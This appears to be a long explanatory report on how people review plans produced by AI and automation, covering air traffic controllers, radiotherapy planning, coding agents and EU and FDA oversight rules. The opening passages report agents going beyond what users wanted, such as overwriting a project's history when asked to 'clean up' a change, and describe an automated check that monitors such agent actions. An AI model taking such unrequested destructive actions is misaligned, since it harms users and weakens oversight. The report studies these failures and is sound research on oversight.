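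The automated check does worse on less obvious cases. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. This is the same problem as a plan that misreads the goal, but here a machine has to judge what the user meant.

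Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used each for different kinds of work. The company also has an interest in agents that run for hours without stopping, and it reports that business customers using the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests.

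It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in use. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* follows a similar rule. He uses the automated check for all his own coding, but goes back to approving each action when the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf. Someone who gets only a few important requests may read them more carefully than someone who gets hundreds, although the test with dangerous commands didn't examine this directly.

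The automated check also covers only some of the mistakes that matter to users. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are destructive, can't be undone or affect things outside the user's own environment. Picking the wrong itinerary for Japan or guessing the price of a child's ticket fits none of these categories, so it causes no alarm and the user has to find the mistake in the result.

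## Why do reviewers turn down sound plans?

When reviewers turn down a sound plan, it is often because they prefer another one. This cause of underreliance hardly exists for assessments. If a radiologist rejects the label "aneurysm", either the radiologist or the label is wrong. But if a dispatcher rejects a route north of a storm and picks one to the south, both routes may be fine, and the dispatcher may simply prefer the southern one. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which could reflect careful review or just different tastes.

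*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* gives an example from radiotherapy. Doctors compared a physician's plans with plans from the clinic's usual process, without knowing which was which, and considered all of them clinically acceptable. For ten prostate cases, the physician who had made the plans preferred the clinic's plan six times and their own twice. A second doctor, who had not been involved in the planning, preferred the physician's plan five times and the clinic's three times. Anyone who counted these choices as detected errors would find faults in both sets of plans, although neither doctor saw any.

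### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers also choose among several good plans. When two aircraft at the same height are due to pass within five nautical miles of each other, the controller can turn either one left or right, or change its speed or height. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin, Clark Borst and colleagues wanted to know whether controllers would more readily accept a computer that solves such conflicts the way they do. The researchers use the term *strategic conformance* for this match between how the machine and the person solve a problem.

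In the main experiment of *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), sixteen air traffic controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. A few weeks later they worked with a computer that proposed a solution to each conflict. All the proposals were human solutions. Half were replays of what the same controller had done earlier, and half were a colleague's different solution to the same conflict. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own work.

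| | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 s |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 s |
| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 s |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 s |

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and faster than other solutions, but they still rejected 64 of 256. The researchers had told them that every proposal would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. All 175 rejections in the experiment were therefore of sound plans, and the instructions probably made rejections more common.

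The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted proposals more often in heavy traffic, and Westin suspects that under time pressure they didn't fully evaluate them. If so, the higher acceptance rate is a sign of weaker review. In half of the runs the computer carried out its proposal after 15 seconds unless the controller objected, and in the other half it needed the controller's consent. The consent rule made no detectable difference, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so the two arrangements were nearly the same in practice.

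### Inconsistency or distrust?

Controllers may have rejected their own solutions because they don't always solve the same conflict in the same way. A simple model shows how inconsistent they would have to be. Suppose each conflict has two solutions, and a controller who meets it again would choose the same one with probability *m*. The controller always accepts the solution they would choose now, and accepts the other with probability *r*. The two acceptance rates are then

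*m* + (1 − *m*)*r* = 0.75 for the controller's own solution, and

(1 − *m*) + *mr* = 0.566 for the colleague's.

Adding the equations gives *r* ≈ 0.32, so *m* ≈ 0.63. If distrust of the machine caused none of the rejections, controllers would have to change their minds more than a third of the time.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested both explanations in 2015 with 14 Swedish controllers. Each controller solved the same disguised conflict four times. Eleven always made the same choice about whether the aircraft they turned went in front of the other or behind it, and the other three chose each option twice. But only six always picked the same aircraft to turn, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

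Whether inconsistency is enough to explain the rejections therefore depends on how much detail the controllers cared about. If they cared only about whether one aircraft passed in front of or behind the other, *m* would be about 0.89, and the model predicts that they would reject only 7% of their own solutions. If they also cared about which aircraft turned and in which direction, inconsistency could easily account for all 25%. These were different controllers with a different conflict, so the comparison is rough. The replays also weren't always exact. Westin and colleagues say that some in the first experiment were averages of a controller's solutions across repetitions, and a controller might reject an average without disagreeing with any of the solutions behind it.

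To test for distrust of automation, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some proposals came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. There may be a mild bias against machines, but the experiment can't show whether it leads to rejections. Two participants also said they had accepted proposals they disagreed with, so even a very high acceptance rate can hide disagreement.

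The other nine participants were trainees, who accepted 14 of 18 proposals in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 others (66.7%). *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that the difference was not significant, but with so few proposals, the study could have missed an effect as large as the one in Ireland.

Some rejections have little to do with the plan itself. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment* (Homola, Morey and colleagues) describes a NASA simulation in which five controllers could ask a computer for a solution whenever they wanted one. They rejected 54% of the 258 solutions they received, yet they rated their confidence in the solutions at 5.5 out of 7 and kept asking for more.

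Accepting a plan often meant extra work, which explains part of this. Controllers rejected 47% of solutions for aircraft that could receive a new route electronically, and 74% for aircraft where they had to read the route out by radio and then enter it into the system. They also rejected 75% of solutions that would have moved an aircraft that another controller was responsible for, compared with 51% for their own aircraft. In the experiment with company emissions tables, the extra work came from flagging errors instead, and people flagged fewer when it took more work.

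Homola and colleagues also think that controllers sometimes requested a solution just to see how it would affect the surrounding traffic. The most common next step after a rejection was to try moving the other aircraft. A controller who asks for two solutions and uses one has an acceptance rate of 50%, even if both were good and helped.

### Matching the controller or explaining the solution

The MAHALO project, a European successor to these experiments, used machine learning to generate the proposals. Its researchers asked whether an AI should match the controller's style or explain its own. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, two of whom they excluded because of faulty data.

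Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand and returned weeks later to review 18 proposals. Some proposals followed the controller's own style, some followed the group's, and some came from an optimised program that ignored both styles and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. The screen showed the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass.

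| Simulation | Proposals that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, over optimised |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers tended to rate the optimised proposals as more like their own solutions than the personal ones, so the personal models had evidently failed to capture their style. Six examples of each conflict per controller were too few to train a reliable model, so the researchers had to build the personal models from patterns they found in the data. The optimised program's target gap also differed between the countries, at about seven nautical miles in Italy and more than ten in Sweden, which may be why the Swedish controllers liked it less.

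The mixed results are therefore weak evidence against the effect in Ireland, where many of the replays were exact. But they suggest the effect will be hard to reproduce with a real system, which has to infer a controller's style from limited data. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable, but the Italian results don't support this.

Explanations had no significant overall effect, but acceptance tended to fall as explanations became fuller when the controller usually left a gap far from the program's target. The researchers split the controllers into two groups by how close their usual gap was to the optimised program's. They report 11 significant differences between the groups, nearly all in the expected direction. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four simulated conflicts allow about 84 comparisons, of which about four would be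 significant by chance alone. The pattern is probably real, but any single difference could be due to chance.

A fuller explanation made it easier for controllers to see that the program had chosen a different gap than they would have. That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean the program made an error. A team that judged explanations by whether they raised acceptance would count this result as a failure. If the team wanted more critical reviewers instead, it might wrongly count the same result as a success.

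Drawing on MAHALO, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) argues that proposals are most beneficial when they match the controller's style and come with little explanation, because explanation isn't needed as long as the system does the right thing. But controllers review proposals because the system may do the wrong thing, and all the proposals in these simulations were meant to be safe.

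### When a real patient is waiting

McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto found in 2021 that preferences can change with the stakes. Their program bases each new radiotherapy plan for prostate cancer on the most similar of 99 earlier patients. For each of 100 patients, oncologists compared an AI plan with one made by a specialist, without knowing which was which. They said whether each plan was acceptable and which they would use. The first 50 patients had already been treated, so the choice didn't affect their care. The other 50 were about to start treatment and would receive the chosen plan.

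According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), oncologists found 89% of AI treatment plans acceptable and preferred the AI plan 72% of the time. They chose it for 83% of past patients but only 61% of patients awaiting treatment.

The AI plans don't seem to have got worse. *ASTRO 2022* (2022), UroToday's report of a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers, says that in both phases about 90% of the AI plans were acceptable and the AI plan was the better one in about 80% of cases. When it was better, oncologists chose it 92% of the time for past patients and 71% for real decisions. By these figures, about 23% of the patients awaiting treatment (0.8 × 0.29) received a human plan even though the AI plan was better by the study's measures.

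Berlin calls this human "(mis)judgment". His colleague Tom Purdie gives a milder explanation in Borfitz (2021), *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*. When the two plans were of similar quality, doctors seemed to choose the one that looked more like those they had used before. This resembles the controllers' preference for their own solutions, except that it became stronger when a patient's health depended on the choice.

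The doctors may also have looked more closely when the decision was real and noticed drawbacks the study didn't measure. Seven oncologists judged the plans for past patients and nine judged those for new ones, so differences between doctors may also explain part of the drop.

The oncologists didn't know which plans were the AI's, so open distrust of a machine can't explain their choices. But they may have guessed. UroToday reports that they tended to believe the plans they chose were human-made, even when the AI had made them. Either they avoided plans that looked machine-made, or they picked the plan they liked and then assumed a person had made it.

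The hospital went on to use AI plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. UHN Research's *AI Treatment Plans Used in Patients* describes a stage when staff made both an AI plan and a manual plan for every patient with localised prostate cancer, so a doctor could reject one without waiting for a replacement. In more than 100 patients after the study, doctors chose the AI plan about 80% of the time, according to UroToday. The software may have improved, doctors may have got used to how its plans look, or they may have begun to examine them less closely. The 80% rate is consistent with all three explanations. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from the company that licenses the technology.

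A recent trial in Heidelberg separates preference from error more clearly. Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, automated the outlining as well as the planning for 22 patients. Doctors who didn't know which plans were automated rated 19 of the automated plans (86%) and 21 of the conventional ones as acceptable. But they chose the conventional plan in 11 cases and the automated one in four, considered the two equivalent in six, and rejected both in one.

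All three unacceptable automated plans had a target that overlapped a nearby organ. The doctors also rejected the conventional plan in one of these cases, so they presumably chose the conventional plan in the other two. That leaves nine patients for whom they chose the conventional plan even though they considered the automated one acceptable. Counting every choice against an automated plan as a detected error would make the software look several times worse than it was.

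These preferences may still carry some information. The automated targets were smaller, with a median of 54 cubic centimetres compared with 68 for the conventional ones, and doctors sometimes thought they didn't extend far enough. For some patients, the doctors who drew the conventional targets had also used scans that the software didn't have. A doctor who prefers the larger target may be following habit or may be right about where the cancer is. In Toronto, the software planned the dose for targets that were already outlined, which may be why its plans did better.

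Neugebauer and colleagues point out that doctors usually see a single plan. They decide whether it is acceptable, not whether they would have preferred another. Comparing two plans side by side probably leads to more rejections over taste, but it also gives doctors something to judge each plan against.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The dispatchers' acceptance rate for new routes didn't show how many dangerous ones they caught, and rejections based on taste make acceptance rates even less informative. If 5% of plans are flawed, a reviewer who catches every flawed plan but also rejects 21% of the sound ones accepts about 75% of all plans. A reviewer who catches no flawed plans and rejects 26% of the sound ones accepts about the same share.

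In the Irish experiment, controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues', even though all of them were sound. Rejections based on preference can therefore easily outnumber the few that prevent harm. Milder disagreement is just as hard to interpret, as when the surgeons stopped well short of a computed border.

### Plans in the reviewer's own style

If many rejections are a matter of taste, a developer can reduce them by imitating the reviewer's taste. Westin and colleagues suggest a new system could start by solving problems the controller's way and move towards better solutions as trust grows. This could get controllers to use a good system they would otherwise ignore. But the trust would come from familiarity, and Westin warns that tailored systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform.

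*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers and finds that people tend to accept tailored advice more often. It also warns that a system designed for high acceptance could become too persuasive, a risk that researchers in air traffic control have rarely considered. It describes a study by Guleria and colleagues in which a very consistent controller accepted another controller's solution only if it looked identical to his or her own. A less experienced controller was willing to adopt the other's solution when it seemed more efficient. If that is typical, tailoring would increase acceptance most among experts, who are also the people most able to notice a bad plan.

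None of the controller experiments described here deliberately included unsafe proposals in the reviewer's own style, so we don't know whether people would miss more unsafe proposals when the style matches their own. Reviewers responded faster to familiar solutions, but this only hints that they might, because familiar solutions also take less time to understand.

A firmer reason for concern is that any system that learns from its reviewer loses some of its value as a second opinion, however carefully the reviewer checks its plans. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller's usual solution is unsafe in 1% of conflicts, and so is that of a system with a different method. If their failures are unrelated, both are unsafe in only 0.01% of conflicts. When only one is unsafe, a careful comparison could expose the problem. But a system that copies the controller perfectly is unsafe in the same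 1% of conflicts as the controller, so comparing their solutions reveals nothing. The pilots who adjusted a program's criteria until it recommended their favourite airport had the same problem.

Letting reviewers edit a plan is another way to satisfy their preferences. In the second Swedish conflict, the optimised program left a gap of 10.5 nautical miles between aircraft. Controllers who usually left a much smaller gap cut this by a median of 3.2 miles when they had the full explanation, which still left more than seven, well above the minimum of five. These edits traded some margin for a shorter detour, and either choice is defensible.

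Other edits make a plan worse, as when users spoiled an agent's sound plan for changing an alarm. Cocchioni and colleagues accept that controllers will sometimes replace an optimal solution with a worse one. They expect the loss to be slight and consider it acceptable, because people responsible for safety also need the authority to change a plan. This judgement is reasonable for a small change of heading, but they present it as a belief, not a measured result.

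The risk is greater when other parts of the plan depend on the edited part. If a doctor enlarges a target without changing the beams, the dose will no longer fit the target. Neugebauer and colleagues therefore propose that doctors correct a faulty outline, then have the software compute a new plan from it. The diagram of safe and unsafe headings similarly lets controllers see whether a turn that widens the gap between two aircraft would bring one of them too close to a third.

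## Which review practices carry over from one setting to another?

Most review practices carry over only to settings where the reason they work still applies. For example, recomputing a radiotherapy plan after a doctor corrects its outline is a good safeguard because software can calculate how the dose depends on the outline. A programmer who edits an agent's code can do something similar by rerunning the tests, but a user who deletes a step from an agent's plan for booking a flight usually has nothing to rerun.

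### Checklists

The checklist that helped physicists find more of the planted errors pointed them to the known failures of one planning system. Nealon and colleagues say it will need adapting for any other system. For such a checklist to help, its writer has to know how the system fails, the failures have to recur, and the reviewer has to recognise them.

The checklist must be short enough to use. In *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked eight physicists how long they would need to work through two professional checklists by hand. For the most complex plans, the median estimate was 73 minutes for a list of more than 150 items and 50 minutes for one of 44, which is more time than most clinics can spend on every plan. Individual estimates for the longer list ranged from 37 to 186 minutes. The paper's summary gives higher figures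 for that list, 102 to 163 minutes.

A short checklist suits route software because the software omits the same things on every flight, such as traffic or forecast uncertainty. Coding agents also repeat some mistakes. In the experiment with silent defects, two of the six functions went wrong in the same way, by treating the first entry in a list as the earliest or the latest. But developers update these agents every few months, so a list of their failures would soon be out of date. A checklist suits general-purpose agents least, since one user may ask for a restaurant booking and the next for a currency exchange.

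Nealon and colleagues also plan to test the reviewers. Physicists will have to find the errors in a set of test plans before they can use the system. If they miss any, they will get more training, and the researchers will add any missing items to the checklist. A software company could do the same to find out how many errors its own reviewers catch.

### Layers of different checks

*Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, 2012) examined how well several checks can detect incidents when used together. Staff at two radiotherapy clinics had reported 4,407 incidents, none of which harmed a patient. The researchers took the 292 that could have been most serious, along with 30 minor ones, and worked out which of 15 common checks could have detected each. Physics plan review could have detected 63% of them, and every other check less than half. Seven checks combined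 could have detected 97%, and adding more did not improve this.

Ford and colleagues counted errors that a check could have detected, whether or not anyone would have noticed them, but Nealon and colleagues describe these as errors that the checks detected.

Seven imperfect checks can reach 97% only if they miss different errors. Suppose physics review detects 63% of errors and six other checks detect 35% each. If the checks fail independently, the share of errors that gets past all seven is

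0.37 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 2.8%.

Now suppose that none of the checks can detect 10% of the errors, perhaps because they all rely on the same wrong tumour outline. Each check can still have the same overall detection rate if it does a little better on the remaining errors, at 70% for physics review and 39% for the others. But the share that gets through is now

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.61⁶ ≈ 11.4%.

Four times as many errors reach the patient, even though no single check looks worse. An eighth check based on the same outline could remove at most 1.4 of those 11.4 percentage points.

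People also miss errors that their check could have exposed. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) analysed near misses that one institution recorded over three years. In 125 cases, physicists reviewed a plan with an error that the review could have caught, and they caught it in 47 (38%). If each of the seven checks in the example caught only 38% of the errors it could catch, and the checks still failed independently, together they would catch about 68% of errors instead of 97%.

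The 38% may be too low, because a physicist who quickly fixes an error might not report it. Physicists found 67% of planted errors in the later experiment by Gopan and colleagues. Still, 97% is better read as an upper limit than as what clinics achieve.

Other fields also use layers of review, but the layers often miss the same errors. A captain and a dispatcher both approve a route, but they may rely on the same software and forecast. Changing what a check relies on may help more than adding another person. The dispatcher could consult a different weather model, and a surgeon could touch a landmark with the probe instead of looking at the screen again. Anthropic's automated check is more independent because it doesn't receive the agent's explanations. Adding human testers to that check barely helped, because they mostly missed the same commands it did.

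### Automated rule checks

A program can compare every plan with fixed rules, such as that the planned dose must equal the prescribed one, and it is just as thorough when staff are busy. In *Automation of DVH constraint checks and physics quality control review*, Wahlstedt and Jensen (2021) ran a program called PlanCheck on 331 radiotherapy plans that had already passed manual review. It made 12,783 checks and found 433 errors, or about 1.3 per plan. Most were minor, but 19 had affected or could have affected the dose to the target, and three could have directed precisely aimed brain treatments to the wrong place.

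These are errors that the reviewers missed and the program caught. The study couldn't count the errors that both missed.

A newer tool had similar results. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, found errors in 48.6% of 463 plans before physicists reviewed them, and in 37.1% of 159 other plans after review. The second rate is about a quarter lower, but this is a poor measure of how well review works, because the plans were different and most of the errors were minor, such as scheduled imaging that didn't match the prescription. Semeniuk and Wroe report that the physicists caught many errors, including severe ones such as a wrong prescribed dose.

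*Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the Plan-Checker Tool, which automated 19 of the 33 items on a clinic's checklist for radiation treatment plans. The tool completed these checks in about three seconds, while a physicist took more than four minutes. Treatment delays due to planning and record errors fell from 121 in the six months before its release to 48 in the six months after. The clinic also gave its radiation therapists a new checklist two months after the release, so the tool may not account for the whole drop.

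Physicists found about as many errors per day as before, an average of four compared with five. Covington and colleagues think the tool made errors easier to spot, so physicists caught some they used to miss. Two of the remaining delays happened because staff overlooked what the tool's report said about a *bolus*, a layer of material placed on the skin to adjust the dose. Staff also weren't required to rerun the tool after a minor revision, so it could miss errors that the revision introduced.

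False alarms can make a rule check useless, as happened when physicists flagged most of the correct margins. A program could avoid many false alarms by ignoring differences of up to 1 mm, since Court and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect different planning programs to agree that closely. It would still catch a 3 mm margin where the standard was 6 mm.

The physicists in that study thought default values would do the most to prevent wrong margins, followed by a warning whenever someone changes them. They ranked both above checklists, training and user guides, though nobody has tested this ranking. The same idea could work for agents. A form for specifying which branches to delete may prevent more mistakes than carefully reading the plan afterwards.

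Rule checks need an exact rule and data that a program can read. Limits on fuel, runway length and drug doses meet both conditions, but the right dose for a particular sepsis patient and what a user meant by "clean up" do not. Even in radiotherapy, Semeniuk and Wroe leave people to judge whether the planner used the correct scan and whether the plan reflects the doctor's intention. In the experiment with planted errors, nobody noticed a wrong scan, but nearly everyone caught a mismatched dose. Automation is therefore taking over checks that people already do fairly well, while people still have to do some of the hardest ones.

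### AI reviewers of code

AI systems that review code can go beyond fixed rules, since they read each change and comment on what looks wrong. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested them on 1,000 past changes to open projects, each with a known bug. The best system, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. A system running on a Claude model released about five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

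Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only later. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of each, so people and the AI together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in this test. The total would have been about 86% if the AI's misses had been unrelated to people's. The AI was therefore more likely to miss bugs that reviewers had also missed, but it still caught many of them. People caught 50% only because the researchers chose the bugs that way, so that figure doesn't measure how good human reviewers are.

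The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private code bases at one company, where more of the bugs took knowledge of the rest of the project to find. Any other field that tries AI reviewers is likely to have the same difficulty, since much of what makes a treatment plan or a route wrong may not be in the plan itself.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results with older models. The best systems found about a third of 174 known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that asked its programmers whether they liked the comments could easily have kept the tool even though it missed most of the bugs.

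Every change in these two tests contained a bug, so the tests don't measure how often an AI reviewer would object to a sound change. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models both correct and faulty versions of more than 700 short programs. The models frequently judged correct code to be defective, and did so more often when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Jin and Chen's remedy is to run the original code and the proposed fix through the same tests before believing the objection. The models they tested are now old, but the remedy should be useful with newer ones too.

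False alarms do more damage when the reviewer can change the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another reviewed them without being able to run them. The reviewer then submitted the final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken | Correct after review |
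|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

If a reviewer fixes a share *f* of the wrong solutions and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones, review helps only when the share of wrong solutions is above *b*/(*f* + *b*). The figures in the table put this threshold at about 7% for Claude's reviews and 29% for GPT-5.5's. Only 8.6% of Claude's solutions were wrong, so GPT-5.5 had few mistakes to fix and many correct solutions it could break. People who edited an agent's everyday plans had the same problem. A reviewer is safer if it only comments and leaves the decision to someone who can run the tests.

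It may help to have code reviewed by a different model from the one that wrote it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% (p = 0.006). Reviews by different models also overlapped less. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining models.

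### Several options instead of one

When software offers several plans, the reviewer has to compare them instead of just looking for a fault in one. The comparison helps only if the plans differ in ways that matter. The program for choosing an airport recommended up to three airports without considering traffic at any of them, and most pilots who had only these recommendations still picked Hanover.

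Options are more informative when they rest on different assumptions. In the Texas storm case, the three best routes under the strictest limits might all have passed on the same side of the storms. If the software had shown the best route with no turbulence next to the best route with light turbulence, pilots would have seen the safer western route immediately.

Doctors in Toronto and Heidelberg compared pairs of complete radiotherapy plans, but the researchers hadn't planted any errors in them. We still don't know whether people catch more bad plans when they see two instead of one.

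When the proposals are code, a computer can compare them. Two agents write the same function, and a program runs both versions on thousands of inputs. Wherever the results differ, either one version is wrong or the request was ambiguous, so the reviewer knows where to look. However, two versions from the same model might share a mistake, which the comparison would miss. For general-purpose agents, the most useful options would be plans based on different readings of the request, such as deleting only the user's branches or deleting everyone's. A surgeon can compare proposed paths before an operation but hardly during it.

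### Planning before seeing the AI's plan

Reviewers who have already made their own plan can notice when the AI's is very different. Participants in the sepsis experiment planned first, but there was no comparison group that saw the AI's advice first. Doctors only partly corrected the wrong bladder and prostate outlines, which is indirect evidence that the starting point matters. More convincing evidence would come from an experiment that planted errors in complete plans and varied only whether reviewers made their own plan before or after seeing the AI's.

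Having reviewers make their own plan isn't enough if they judge it more harshly than the machine's, as several pilots did in the Texas storm case. But those pilots had seen the machine's suggestion before they drew anything, and pilots who commit to a route first might be less quick to abandon it.

The main obstacle is time. Suppose 2% of plans are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of these if they make their own plan first, compared with 60% if they don't. Planning first then catches one more faulty plan for every 250 reviewed. If it adds ten minutes to each review, that is about 42 hours of work for each additional faulty plan caught. A hospital might willingly spend that time to avoid irradiating the wrong tissue, but hardly anyone would to avoid a bad restaurant booking. For most agent tasks, and for large code changes, a user who made the whole plan first would have little reason to use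 the AI at all.

Reviewers could save time by deciding only the most important point before seeing the AI's plan. The sepsis doctors wrote down two doses. A pilot could choose which side of the storm to fly around, and a programmer could write down what a charge and an equal refund should add up to before opening the agent's code. Nobody has tested this shorter method in aviation or programming. Reviewers would also need enough expertise to get that point right and enough time to think, which a pilot in a stall doesn't have.

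### Questions and stopping points

Asking reviewers what a plan assumes takes little time and could work in any setting where they can read the plan's steps. In the experiment with writing tasks, this question worked better than a what-if question, but neither was clearly better than asking no question.

This doesn't necessarily count against asking pilots what would happen if a storm moved 50 miles. People in that experiment had to choose for themselves which step to worry about, whereas the storm question is about a known weakness of the software. Whoever writes such a question can use what they know about the system's failures, as with a checklist. But thinking alone can't answer some questions, such as whether the registration has shifted during surgery, which the surgeon needs a measurement to determine.

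Reviews at set points during execution can use information that didn't exist when someone approved the plan. They help only if someone can still stop the plan and the review comes before the harm. In radiotherapy, the best combination of checks that Ford and colleagues found includes a weekly chart check and measurements of the beam during treatment. But if a weekly check finds an error after the first five of 20 sessions, the patient has already received a quarter of the dose. A company can limit the damage from a faulty code change by releasing it to a small share of users first, but a silent defect may cause no complaints for months.

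When people oversee agents, it matters a great deal where the agent stops for review. Checking each action helped people get more trips right, but testers who had to approve a stream of commands let most of the dangerous ones through. Reviewers would probably give more attention to a few stops just before payments, deletions and other steps that can't be undone than to a hundred routine requests. Straight after a revision is another good time to stop, because the earlier approval no longer covers the whole plan, as the clinic with the Plan-Checker Tool learned.

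### What the law asks of the person who approves

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions for systems that provide "information or recommendations", without distinguishing between the two. The article doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer should catch, and it requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In those cases, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

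Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The FDA treats software that gives a single recommendation differently from software that gives a list of options. Its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains which software for health professionals is excluded from regulation as a medical device. Software can be excluded if it doesn't analyse medical images, supports a professional's decision with recommendations, and lets the professional independently review the basis for them. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific treatment instead of a list of options didn't qualify. Under the 2026 version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device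 rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This rule makes sense if a list keeps the doctor's own judgement involved. But a list didn't protect the pilots who chose Hanover. Being able to review the basis of a recommendation doesn't guarantee protection either, since the sepsis doctors didn't look significantly more at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe. An organisation can comply with both sets of rules and still not know how many bad plans its reviewers approve.

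### Practices and settings

In this table, "tested" means at least one of the studies described so far tried the practice in that setting or applied it to past cases, whether or not it helped. "Plausible" means the practice could work there but none of these studies tried it.

| Practice | Flight routing | Radiotherapy | Drug treatment | Surgical navigation | AI-written code | General-purpose agents |
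|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of known failures | Plausible: omissions stay the same | Tested: errors found rose from 68% to 88% | Plausible: if dosing errors recur | Plausible: registration fails in known ways | Plausible: some mistakes recur, but agents change | Unsuited: tasks vary too much |
| Independent check | Plausible: other forecasts exist | Tested: redrawn margins caused false alarms | Plausible: a pharmacist can recheck the records | Plausible: landmarks can expose a shift | Tested: adding another model's review found more errors | Tested: a separate model blocked 89% of dangerous commands |
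| Layers of different checks | Plausible: if captain and dispatcher use different data | Tested: up to 97% of past incidents detectable | Plausible: several staff see each patient | Plausible: before surgery, with little time during it | Tested: people and AI missed partly different bugs | Tested: people added 0.6 points to an automated check |
| Automated rule checks | Plausible: fuel limits are exact | Tested: found errors in approved plans | Plausible: for maximum doses, not the best dose | Tested: automatic stops spared bone but took time | Tested: silent defects passed | Plausible: for spending limits, not for intentions |
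| Several options | Tested: all options shared an omission | Tested: choices often reflected taste | Plausible: if the options really differ | Plausible: before surgery only | Plausible: a computer can compare results | Plausible: for different readings of a request |
| Planning first | Plausible: except in emergencies | Plausible: hand-drawn prostates were more accurate | Tested: 83% of unsafe doses stopped, with no comparison group | Plausible: surgeons can mark a path beforehand | Unsuited: too slow for whole changes | Unsuited: saves the user no work |
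| Questions about assumptions | Plausible: forecasts can be wrong | Plausible: for reviewers who know the anatomy | Plausible: if there is time to think | Unsuited: a shift needs a measurement | Plausible: for unusual inputs | Tested: no clear gain over no question |
| Review at set points | Plausible: forecasts change during the flight | Tested: weekly checks could have detected some past incidents | Plausible: the patient's response is visible | Plausible: before steps that can't be undone | Plausible: through gradual release | Tested: correct trips rose from 5% to 23% |
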